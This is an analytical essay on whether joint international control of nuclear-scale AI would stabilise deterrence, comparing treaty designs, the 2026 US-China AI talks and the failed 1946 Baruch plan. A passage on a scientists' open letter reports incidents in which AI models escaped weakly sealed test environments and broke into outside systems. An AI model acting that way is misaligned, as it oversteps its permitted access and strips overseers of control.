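# Would joint international control of nuclear-scale AI stabilise deterrence or empower irrational actors?

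## What joint control means and what the dispute is about

Joint international control of artificial intelligence is the idea that several states together should hold power over the most dangerous AI systems, rather than a single government or company. In 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy, in which an international authority would own and run the dangerous parts. No such authority exists for AI, but researchers have published a range of designs for one since 2023, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risk.

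The dispute is about how joint control would affect deterrence. Supporters say it would remove the motive to race for a dominant AI or to attack a rival who is about to get one. Critics say it would entrench today's leaders, could collapse suddenly, and might give a reckless leader, a thief or a sect access to the technology. Both sides rely on a few terms whose meanings are less settled than they seem.

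### The terms

Nuclear-scale AI means AI whose use, theft or loss could do harm, or give military advantage, comparable to nuclear weapons. People disagree about whether any given system qualifies. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty whose preamble rates the risks from AI as at least equal to those of nuclear war. President Trump, speaking in Shenzhen in November 2026, called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to the US broadcaster VOA. Theft and loss also work differently than with warheads. A thief can steal an AI system by copying its model weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and the owner may notice nothing missing. Loss can mean that developers lose control of a system and it acts against their instructions.

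Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it gains. Let *G* be the gain the actor expects, *L* the loss it expects to suffer if the other side responds, and *p* the probability it assigns to a response. The threat works when *pL* > *G*. If an aggressor values a territory at 10 and expects to lose 100 from retaliation, the threat works as long as it thinks retaliation is more than 10% likely. The term "irrational actor", used loosely for an actor whom threats do not restrain, is ambiguous partly because these quantities are the actor's own estimates. It can describe someone who does not mind *L* or someone who badly misjudges *p*.

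A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. In the formula, such a lead sharply reduces *p*, the chance of retaliation. Suppose AI let a state locate its rival's missile submarines and disrupt the rival's chain of command, cutting *p* from 90% to 5%. The expected loss from seizing the territory would fall from 90 to 5, below the gain of 10, and deterrence would fail even though the rival still had all its warheads. Whether AI could do anything like this is conjecture, but it matters because governments act on what they expect.

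Crisis stability is a condition in which no side gains by striking first, even when it fears attack. For example, a state might expect to lose 60 units if it struck first, because the rival would retaliate with its surviving weapons, and 100 if the rival struck first. If the state puts the chance of an attack at 10%, its expected loss from waiting is 10, so it waits. Striking first would look better only if it put that chance above 60%. If both sides have weapons that would survive any first strike, a state loses as much by striking first as by being struck first, so striking first is never better than waiting, however likely an attack seems.

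The prospect of decisive advantage adds a second expected loss from waiting. Suppose the same state believes there is a 70% chance that its rival will gain a decisive advantage unless stopped, and that this would mean a loss of 90. Waiting now has an expected loss of 10 + 63 = 73, which is more than the 60 from attacking, so the state has a reason to attack a rival that may have no plan to attack it. (The figures are invented, and they assume that a strike would stop the rival's project.) Supporters of joint control most want to prevent this kind of pre-emptive attack. The example also shows why fear of an imminent attack and fear of being overtaken call for different remedies.

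These definitions are needed because governments can use "stability" to mean different things. After Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, both governments spoke of strategic stability. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two official accounts and found that the term had a different meaning in each.

### Four powers, and who would hold them

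Joint control is an arrangement in which several states share the legal or physical power to build, use, inspect or stop nuclear-scale AI. Much of the confusion about "international control" seems to come from treating these four powers as one. Building means training the system, and using means running it and deciding what it works on. Inspecting means seeing what others are building and running, and stopping means halting a training run, cutting off the supply of chips or shutting down a data centre. An inspector with a treaty right to enter a data centre has legal power, which lasts as long as the host honours the treaty. A state that holds one of two keys needed to start the data centre has physical power, which it keeps even after another party abandons the treaty.

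In an early attempt to sort such functions, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) listed eight things an international body might do for AI, from safety research to controlling inputs such as chips, and asked which problems each would help with. They concluded in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that monitoring compliance and controlling inputs would help with geopolitical risk, that joint development and shared access might, and that setting safety standards would not. If that is right, a body that only writes standards would leave the deterrence problem largely unchanged.

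Under an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), states would share mainly the power to inspect. IAEA inspectors check that states do not divert civil nuclear material into weapons. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out how an AI version could grow from national law. A company would notify its own government before starting a very large training run. The usual threshold in 2024 was 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in training. The company would show that it protects the model from theft, and the largest data centres would send usage reports to auditors. In one method Belfield cites, auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the check does not reveal what the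 chip is computing. Independent testers would examine the finished model, and the regulator could eventually gain the power to refuse its release.

An International AI Agency would then check that each country's regime does what the government claims. Belfield proposes that the agency start with evaluations of models, move on to agreed safeguards and monitoring, and only later try out inspections of data centres. Under a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, states without an agency-certified regime could not import the most advanced chips. He models this treaty on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and thinks it could work because so few firms make the chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control.

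In this design, the countries that export chips, rather than the inspectors, would have the power to stop others, and they could use it only against importers. A state that learned to make its own advanced chips would have much less to lose by refusing inspection. Belfield also grants that his scenarios become much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread over many sites make giant data centres unnecessary.

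Treaties that ban training above a limit go further, because they take the power to build away from everyone. The best-known recent example is a draft agreement published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and verify their use, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. Under Miotti's earlier and shorter treaty, from 2023, states would prohibit the development, possession and use, civilian or military, of any system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules. Governments would report the locations of their large concentrations of chips, accept verification of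 both declared and undeclared sites, and rehearse emergency plans for halting a training run. A yearly conference would review the limit, which Miotti expects to fall as better algorithms get more out of the same compute (the processing power used to train and run AI, supplied mainly by specialised chips).

These limits are strict. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a fifth of the level at which his inspectors would get involved, and twenty times the level at which Miotti's treaty would make the model illegal to possess. The treaty is vaguer about enforcement. Each government would enforce the ban in its own territory, and the parties would promise to negotiate in good faith to create an agency to check compliance. That agency could later lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

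States that ran a single joint laboratory with a monopoly would share all four powers at once. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed such a laboratory in 2023, calling it the Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would fund it, guard it closely, share in the benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Miotti argues in his later treaty paper that the world could then keep using safe systems, while dangerous ones would be held back until experts and policymakers were confident of handling them. The three set aside the question of political feasibility in their proposal.

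This plan is closer to the authority in the 1946 plan than to CERN, the European physics laboratory to which people often compare it. CERN does not forbid others from building accelerators. The CERN-like AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe has no monopoly either, and would depend on companies for access to their models. The country hosting a monopoly laboratory could use its own police to seize the building and the weights, whatever share of the votes the other members held, unless they also had some physical control over the system. Somebody also has to settle how members decide whether and how to use the system when two of them are on the brink of war with each other.

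Two further designs involve less sharing. In a joint commercial project, several governments and firms own the developer together, as in the "Intelsat for AGI" proposal, named after the satellite consortium. Belfield's version is a partnership between the United States, its allies and the big technology companies. It would begin with a pilot, then absorb the remaining Western projects, and reach agreements with adversaries only in its last phase. Until then, only these partners would share control, and the project would look to China much like a single controller. The least centralised design keeps rival national projects and puts them under shared rules. One example is the "Plan A" of *AI 2040*, in which each side can destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats.

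| Proposal | Who builds | Who uses | Who inspects | Who stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | States and companies, as now | States and companies, as now | An international agency | National regulators; chip exporters, by refusing supply |
| Ban treaty | Nobody above the limit | Nobody above the limit | Governments by self-report, then a new agency | Each government on its own soil |
| Joint laboratory with a monopoly | The laboratory alone | Its member states, by common decision | Members, over everyone else | Members, through the moratorium |
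| Joint commercial project | The shared company | Owners and customers | Owners, inside the project | The founding governments |
| Rival national projects under shared rules | Each state | Each state | The other parties or an agency | Each party, by law or by threat |

### The two arguments

Written out as premises, the argument that joint control stabilises deterrence runs as follows.

1. Some AI is, or soon will be, nuclear-scale, and a state that got it well ahead of its rivals might gain a decisive advantage.
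2. A state that fears a rival's decisive advantage has a reason to race, and a reason to attack if it is losing the race.
3. Joint control lowers that fear, because each party can see what the others are building or has a share in the only project.
4. The parties would notice a breakout, that is, a member leaving or cheating to reach a dangerous capability, early enough to respond, so breakout would not pay.
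5. Joint control does not make it easier for actors whom threats cannot restrain to obtain the technology.
6. So deterrence is more stable under joint control than under the alternatives.

The opposing argument begins in the same place.

1. Some AI is, or soon will be, nuclear-scale.
2. Incumbents, the states and companies already in the lead when governments write the rules, would shape those rules in their own favour. States left outside would have a reason to build in secret.
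3. Inspectors cannot reliably see progress in software, and the restraint of the others makes cheating more rewarding. The agreement would therefore fail suddenly, with the honest parties furthest behind.
4. Sharing power multiplies the governments, officials and engineers who can reach the system, and with them the ways to seize it or steal it.
5. Threats would not restrain some of the people who got hold of it that way.
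6. So joint control makes catastrophe more likely than the alternatives would.

Both arguments depend on the claim about nuclear-scale AI, so anyone who rejects it can dismiss them. Those who accept it disagree on questions of fact: whether inspectors would catch a breakout in time, what those excluded from joint control would do, and how many more people could gain access to the model weights under joint control.

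The answers probably depend on the design. Access is a serious worry for a joint laboratory, where staff from many countries work with the same model weights. It is much less of a worry for an inspectorate, because inspectors can count chips without access to a model. Entrenchment looks most serious under a chip agreement, where the exporters decide who may buy. A ban treaty gives nobody new access, so its success depends on detecting cheating.

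Joint control could stabilise deterrence and also help irrational actors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it cut the yearly chance of a great-power war over AI from 2% to 1% but raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic theft from 0.5% to 1%. The critics would be right that it helped thieves, but the total risk would still fall, from about 2.5% to 2%. If the chance of theft rose to 2% instead, the total would rise to about 3%, and the critics would also be right that joint control increased the danger overall.

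Joint control therefore has to be judged against the alternatives. One is a single controller, a state, company or other body that alone decides how such AI is built and used. Another is a set of rivals who hold each other back by threats. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The world of late 2026 is closer to the rivals, though it has no agreed system of threats. A third alternative, a world without nuclear-scale AI, is possible only if nobody can build such AI or if something like a ban treaty holds. A critic who shows that a tyrant could capture a joint authority also has to show that this is more likely than the capture of a single controller, where one coup is enough. A supporter who shows that racing is dangerous also has to show that joint control is safer, since a broken agreement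 might be followed by a faster race than the one it interrupted.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

No state has handed any of the four powers to a joint body, though the United States and China have begun talks on AI. When their officials first met, in Geneva in May 2024, China asked for the United Nations to be the main channel of AI governance and objected to US restrictions on its AI sector, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Later that year the two governments agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

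The next step came when Xi visited the White House in September 2026. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) quotes both official accounts. According to the American account, the two sides agreed on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (SI is the Trump administration's name for AI) and a channel between the two capitals for AI incidents. The Chinese account mentions continuing to exchange views on risks and benefits, jointly preventing misuse, and keeping AI under human control. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

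Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pressed for the channel, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would let them compare methods but would not give either side a right to test the other's models.

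Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The understanding is spoken, and VOA found it in no written statement issued after the talks. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. It adds that nobody has said whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how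 anyone would monitor compliance.

War on the Rocks classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. That seems right, and the label also fits the Shenzhen understanding. Each state still builds what it likes, and neither may inspect or stop the other. The promise about military use is two parallel statements of intent, which either president could drop without breaking a treaty.

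Measures of this sort can still be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The two countries reached an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972 and another in 1987 on centres for exchanging warnings about nuclear risks. In October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin over election interference. But such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

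A hotline alone might not stop the state that faced a loss of 73 from waiting and 60 from striking. Even if a perfect hotline removed its fear of an imminent attack, the loss from waiting would be 63, and striking would still look better because the state would still fear being overtaken. Halving the perceived chance of being overtaken, from 70% to 35%, would reduce the loss from waiting to about 42 even without a hotline. Supporters of joint control want to reduce this larger fear. False alarms are still a real danger, and War on the Rocks refers to a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly set off a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. A channel for incidents is a sensible response to that danger.

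It is fairly clear from the two governments' own statements why they have gone no further. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in the development of advanced AI and for continued limits on chip sales to China. Trump played down the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report in Business Standard. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that Bessent had already warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race. After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). He also said he opposed "any form of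 globalist regulation", which seems to rule out most of the designs in the table.

While Washington objects to losing its lead, Beijing objects to rules that would make that lead permanent. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports a foreign ministry spokesman's response to the calls for a slowdown. He said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and he asked for open and inclusive development. The state newspaper Global Times more bluntly called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China, as quoted in Business Standard.

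China has some grounds for its suspicion. Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be AI talks if China were ahead, and that the United States would write its own best practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The United States and its allies also hold the closest thing that exists to a power to stop AI development. Ho and colleagues list export controls by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands as the one real case of states controlling the inputs to AI. Washington tightened its controls again on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, this time covering data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent says China is trying to build its own chip industry but is many years behind. If it succeeds, the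 sanction behind Belfield's inspectorate will be much weaker against China, the country it most needs to constrain.

Demand for an international body has grown outside government. On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for one (*Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, Report, 2026, citing Reuters). The body would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents, which it would eventually make public. The signatories want developers to keep the most advanced models cut off from outside networks at first and to accept independent oversight. They argue that voluntary commitments are not enough, after a series of incidents in which models got out of weakly sealed test environments and broke into outside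 systems. Common standards and a registry would amount to a modest share in the power to inspect, well short of a power to stop. A few days before the letter, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

The latest move on oversight is national. In late September, six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They later accepted deadlines for carrying it out, at a meeting that Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) dates to 3 December. They are to hire their own outside auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). The accord gives no other government a say in what the controls must be.

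## The 1946 plan for an international atomic authority

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up to an international authority. It had already promised to seek international control in a declaration with Britain and Canada in November 1945. The three leaders said control was needed because the bomb was more destructive than any earlier weapon, there was no adequate defence against it, and no nation could keep a monopoly on it. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which asked five consultants to work out a plan. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was its physicist, and the other three came from large telephone, chemical and electrical companies.

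Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) spent seven weeks on *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, soon known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, and it remains the most detailed official proposal for sharing all four of the powers to build, use, inspect and stop.

### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

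The consultants first tried to design an inspection system. This was difficult because uranium goes through much the same mines, refineries and reactors whether it ends up in a power station or a bomb. If states ran these plants and only promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to work out what the operators intended.

An example with invented figures shows why this is hard. Suppose one of the world's 100 lawful plants is secretly diverting material. Inspectors raise the alarm at 90% of diverting plants, and mistakenly at 5% of compliant ones. That produces about five false alarms for each true one, so an alarm is weak evidence of diversion, and a government that wants to avoid a quarrel can always dismiss it as a mistake.

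Barnard and colleagues thought the human problems were even worse than the technical ones. By one estimate they cited, a single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people of any rank as well as the instruments. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the operators, since nobody can search for a factory whose working principle they have never heard of. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take a job of policing and auditing, and they expected disputes over officials who obstructed, bribed or threatened inspectors. They also saw that the system would produce some of the violations it was meant to prevent, because a state that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme itself.

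They concluded unanimously that inspection alone offered no prospect of security as long as nations ran the dangerous activities themselves. They therefore proposed making those activities illegal for anyone but the Authority, whatever the purpose. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, and nobody has to prove what the ore was for. In the example, the calculation no longer includes 99 honest national plants, because any national plant that inspectors find is a violation.

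Control had to begin at the mine because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and experts then believed that rich deposits occurred only under special geological conditions. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the refineries, the separation plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives so that no government would know more about them than the Authority did. States and companies could still use radioactive tracers and small research reactors, and later power reactors, under licence. The consultants estimated that about half of all atomic power would come from the Authority's own plants.

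Inspection would remain, but on a smaller scale. Much of it would happen during other work, when the Authority's geologists surveyed for ore or its engineers advised the operators of a licensed reactor. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might ask the International Court to request access.

The licensed reactors would run on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb without a major industrial effort. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), an Oxford study seeking lessons for AI, notes that denaturing in this sense is not technically possible. The line between safe and dangerous activities, on which the whole plan depended, was therefore less secure than its designers thought. They did expect the line to move, and wanted the Authority to keep re-examining it.

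### What would stop a host from seizing the plants

The consultants accepted that the Authority could not defend its plants against their host countries, and that a United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations in a "strategic balance", so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have similar plants on theirs. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which reproduces this chapter, gives their estimate that a state would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to influence a war. Small stockpiles and cautious plant design would help to keep that delay long.

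The value of the balance is easiest to see as a lead in months. Suppose first that one state hosts every plant and needs 12 months after seizing them to build a useful arsenal, while its rivals start from nothing and need 60. It would be the only armed state for four years. Now suppose that each major power hosts similar plants, and that the others notice the seizure after one month and take over their own. They would have their bombs in month 13, and the seizure would have bought a lead of one month. (The 60 months come from Acheson's committee, which considered the case of an industrial nation able to arm itself within five years. The one month is invented.)

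This is deterrence within a system of joint control. The Authority would have removed the finished weapons but kept the ability to make them as a threat. An aggressor would expect to gain less because its lead would be short, and would still expect to lose a lot because its victims would soon be armed. Barnard and colleagues wrote that the plan in full operation could "create deterrents to the initiation of schemes of aggression". The contrast that much of the present argument over AI draws between joint control and deterrence is therefore partly false.

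The scheme had weak points. A state could secretly prepare for the steps that follow a seizure. If it had already built its bomb workshops and needed only 4 months instead of 12, its lead in the example would grow from one month to nine. A frightened government might also seize its own plants because it expected a rival to do so, and the rival could not easily tell this from aggression. If the Authority collapsed, each new host country would be about a year from a bomb, whereas most would have been many years away without the plan. The balance relied on hosts fearing retaliation, and the plan would have given any host that did not the means to build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the plan never specified which countries would be hosts.

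### Baruch and the veto

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority but changed several of the proposal's terms. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he left mining and refining to private industry and had the Authority manage only what was potentially dangerous to world security. But in his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for bringing uranium and thorium under the Authority's "dominion", with the form of control depending on the deposit.

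Baruch's main addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance, for illegally possessing or using a bomb, possessing or separating bomb material, seizing a plant, obstructing the Authority or running a dangerous project without its licence. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the episode, the original plan relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate penalties. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such a penalty, including one against itself. Baruch said that no veto should protect a state that broke its promise not to develop atomic weapons. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he told the Commission. He thought a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

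This may not have added much to deterrence. Zaidi and Dafoe judge the veto "probably strategically worthless", because once the agreement broke down the only real sanction was the threat of war, which a state could make with or without the Council's permission. If the Soviet Union had seized its plants, the United States would have decided for its own reasons whether to fight.

Losing the veto, however, would have put the Soviet Union at risk even if it never meant to cheat. When the Commission voted, ten members supported the American plan and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. A state so heavily outnumbered could expect the majority to decide any doubtful case against it. A threat of punishment deters cheating only if a state expects to avoid punishment by complying, and the Soviet government had little reason to expect that.

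### Who would disarm first

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that would instead begin with disarmament. The parties would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations severely, according to a press report of the time, the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Each state would therefore punish offenders on its own territory. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, two committees under the Security Council would handle the exchange of information and compliance, and the veto would remain. In July Gromyko argued that making atomic weapons was incompatible with using atomic energy only for peace, as reported in Papers Past's *Russian Plan for Control Convention*.

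Baruch offered to stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. The American and Soviet governments both said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but each proposed an order in which the other would take the greater risk first. Theorists call this a commitment problem. Both sides might prefer the completed bargain to no bargain, but neither can bind itself to carry on after the other has made its concession.

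| Step in the American plan | What changes hands | Who is exposed if the other side stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Talks at the United Nations | The United States explains the theory | The United States, slightly: a capable rival might save up to one year out of five |
| Control of raw materials | Every state admits surveyors and puts its uranium under the Authority | The Soviet Union: it has revealed its resources, while the United States still has its bombs and plants |
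| Control of production | The United States hands over plants and know-how, and the Authority builds plants abroad | Both: each can seize what is on its soil, but the United States may still hold bombs |
| Control of weapons | The United States gives up its bombs | Both, about equally: each is roughly a year from new ones |

The second step was the main obstacle to agreement. Washington knew little about the Soviet Union and would have learned a great deal from a survey of its uranium and access to its territory. By then, the United States would have conceded nothing it couldn't easily do without. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the Americans could abandon the process partway through without losing much. Baruch also left open who would decide that the controls were "adequate", which was the condition for American disarmament. Barnard and colleagues had reassured American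 readers that if the effort collapsed during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position", but the same assurance could alarm a Soviet reader.

Gromyko's sequence shifted the risk to the United States. If the Soviet Union had gone no further than the first three months, the United States would have destroyed its bombs in return for a promise, with no way to check whether Soviet scientists were working on one. The Americans would still have had their plants, uranium and trained staff, so they would probably have rebuilt their bombs before the Soviets could build one. But they wanted the bomb for more than atomic deterrence. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that Washington saw Soviet troops as a threat to eastern Europe while its own conventional forces were rapidly going home. Giving up the bomb first would have left that imbalance in place.

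An example with invented numbers shows how much trust either order required. For each side, having no agreement counts as 0, a completed agreement as a gain of 10, and being left exposed halfway as a loss of 30. A side can expect to gain by going first only if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to finish. If each thinks the chance is 50%, both will refuse to go first, although both would gain from the completed agreement. If the process is divided into small alternating steps, so that neither side can lose more than 3 at any step, the confidence required falls to about 23%, and each completed step gives the parties some reason to trust each other at the next.

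The United Nations resolution that created the Commission had asked for stages of this kind, each building confidence for the next. But important steps were hard to divide, because once the Americans had disclosed knowledge or the Soviet Union had revealed a uranium deposit, neither could make it secret again. The American plan also put the most revealing Soviet concession near the beginning and the most important American one at the end.

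In January 1952 the Soviet government proposed that prohibition and control take effect simultaneously, with limits on the control body's power to interfere, according to an American chronology published by the human-rights organisation ICAAD. The Soviet Union had its own bomb by then. A common starting date would not have removed the difficulty even in 1946, because a state can dismantle a few bombs in weeks, but an authority needs years to survey the world's uranium.

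### Why the talks failed

The talks ended in deadlock when the Soviet Union abstained at the end of December 1946, which the other members understood as an effective veto. According to Atomic Archive, the Soviet Union objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, and it was also unwilling to surrender its veto. Throughout the talks, the United States kept building bombs and the Soviet Union kept trying to build one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

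Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were necessary to produce it. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945. In February and March 1946, while the consultants were writing, a Soviet spy ring came to light, the Soviet Union missed a deadline over Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. By the middle of the year, they find, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The Soviet Union was doing the same, and also hoped to learn about the American programme.

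Soviet bomb work is a strong explanation for the plan's failure, because the programme never paused and the bombing of Hiroshima had sped it up. If Stalin had decided to have a bomb whatever happened, no wording of the American offer would have made a difference. The Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest he had, but do not prove it. They show Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov following the negotiations closely, without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have done much less work on the Soviet side than on the American.

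The American terms are harder to judge, because nobody tested better ones. For example, Washington never offered to freeze bomb production while the Authority surveyed Soviet uranium. A State Department plan of December 1945 would have let the parties begin one stage before finishing the previous one, but Baruch's plan went back to fixed stages. If both governments were largely bargaining for show by the summer, we can infer little from the refusal of one offer about what a sincere Soviet government would have accepted.

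Soviet fear of inspection was probably real, but it does not seem to have been permanent. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe how the START I treaty on strategic weapons later let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's sites, at short notice if they were suspicious, and watch some of them around the clock. By then each side had a large arsenal, so inspection could not reveal a fatal weakness, as it could have in 1946. This suggests that the Soviet Union had objected as much because it was behind as because it opposed foreign inspectors as such, though its leadership was also very different by the time of START I.

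I can't rank these explanations exactly. The problem of sequence explains why even two sincere governments might have reached a deadlock, while the Soviet bomb programme and Washington's loss of interest explain why neither tried very hard to break it.

### Russell and the single controller

The alternative to sharing the bomb was to use the American monopoly while it lasted. People usually associate this idea with the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued after the war that the United States should press the Soviet Union to accept a world authority, under threat of war if necessary. It is less certain that he was willing to start that war if the Soviets refused. He may have favoured the threat because he expected them to give way, and he later gave differing accounts of his position. The official papers of 1946 neither settle what he meant nor show that Washington adopted the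 idea.

To work, an American nuclear threat needed enough bombs, a government willing to use them, and time. Zaidi and Dafoe put the American stockpile at fewer than 20 warheads in 1947. Barnard and colleagues doubted that American institutions would allow a surprise attack, and counted the country's reluctance to start wars as a disadvantage in an atomic age. They thought the position would change profoundly within five to twenty years, and the Soviet test came in just over three. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Byrnes turned to cooperation in late 1945 partly because he had found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets.

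In terms of the deterrence formula, a Soviet leader could doubt that the Americans would carry out the threat, and could also hope to survive the loss if they did. A bloodless success therefore looks unlikely, though nobody can be sure, because Washington never made the threat. A single controller would have avoided the problem of sequence only by forcing the other side to make every concession. The Baruch Plan may have looked to Moscow like a milder version of this, since the United States would keep its bombs during the transition and no country could veto punishment.

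### What one failure can show about AI

Writers on AI have drawn different lessons from the 1946 plan. *Cold War to Code War* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, blames states' reluctance to give up sovereignty for the plan's failure. It suggests building trust first, through shared standards and outside audits, on the way to an ambitious international organisation. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a monopoly. Both readings fit the events, so this case alone cannot decide between them.

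The plan's failure is also weak evidence about the odds that similar plans would succeed. If someone thinks a 40% success rate and a 10% success rate are equally likely, one failure should lower their confidence in the 40% figure only from 50% to 40%, because failure was the more likely result at either rate. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise call the episode a single observation and recommend studying how the participants reasoned rather than how it ended. The episode does refute the claim that governments never consider such schemes, since the United States made this one its official policy while it was the only state with nuclear weapons.

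Like Gromyko's proposal, the Biological Weapons Convention relies on national promises, with no formal inspections. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union secretly broke it until defectors exposed its weapons programme. This gives some support to the American view that a ban without verification is weak, but it does not show that the leading state can reasonably ask everyone else to open up to inspection first.

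The technologies also differ, and most of the differences Zaidi and Dafoe list make AI look harder to control. Private companies lead its development, it is already part of the ordinary economy, and its supply chain seems harder to police without disrupting industry. Its dangers are also less visible than those of nuclear weapons were after Hiroshima. On the other hand, they wrote in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than in 1946 and had less directly opposed interests. The claim about interests may no longer hold.

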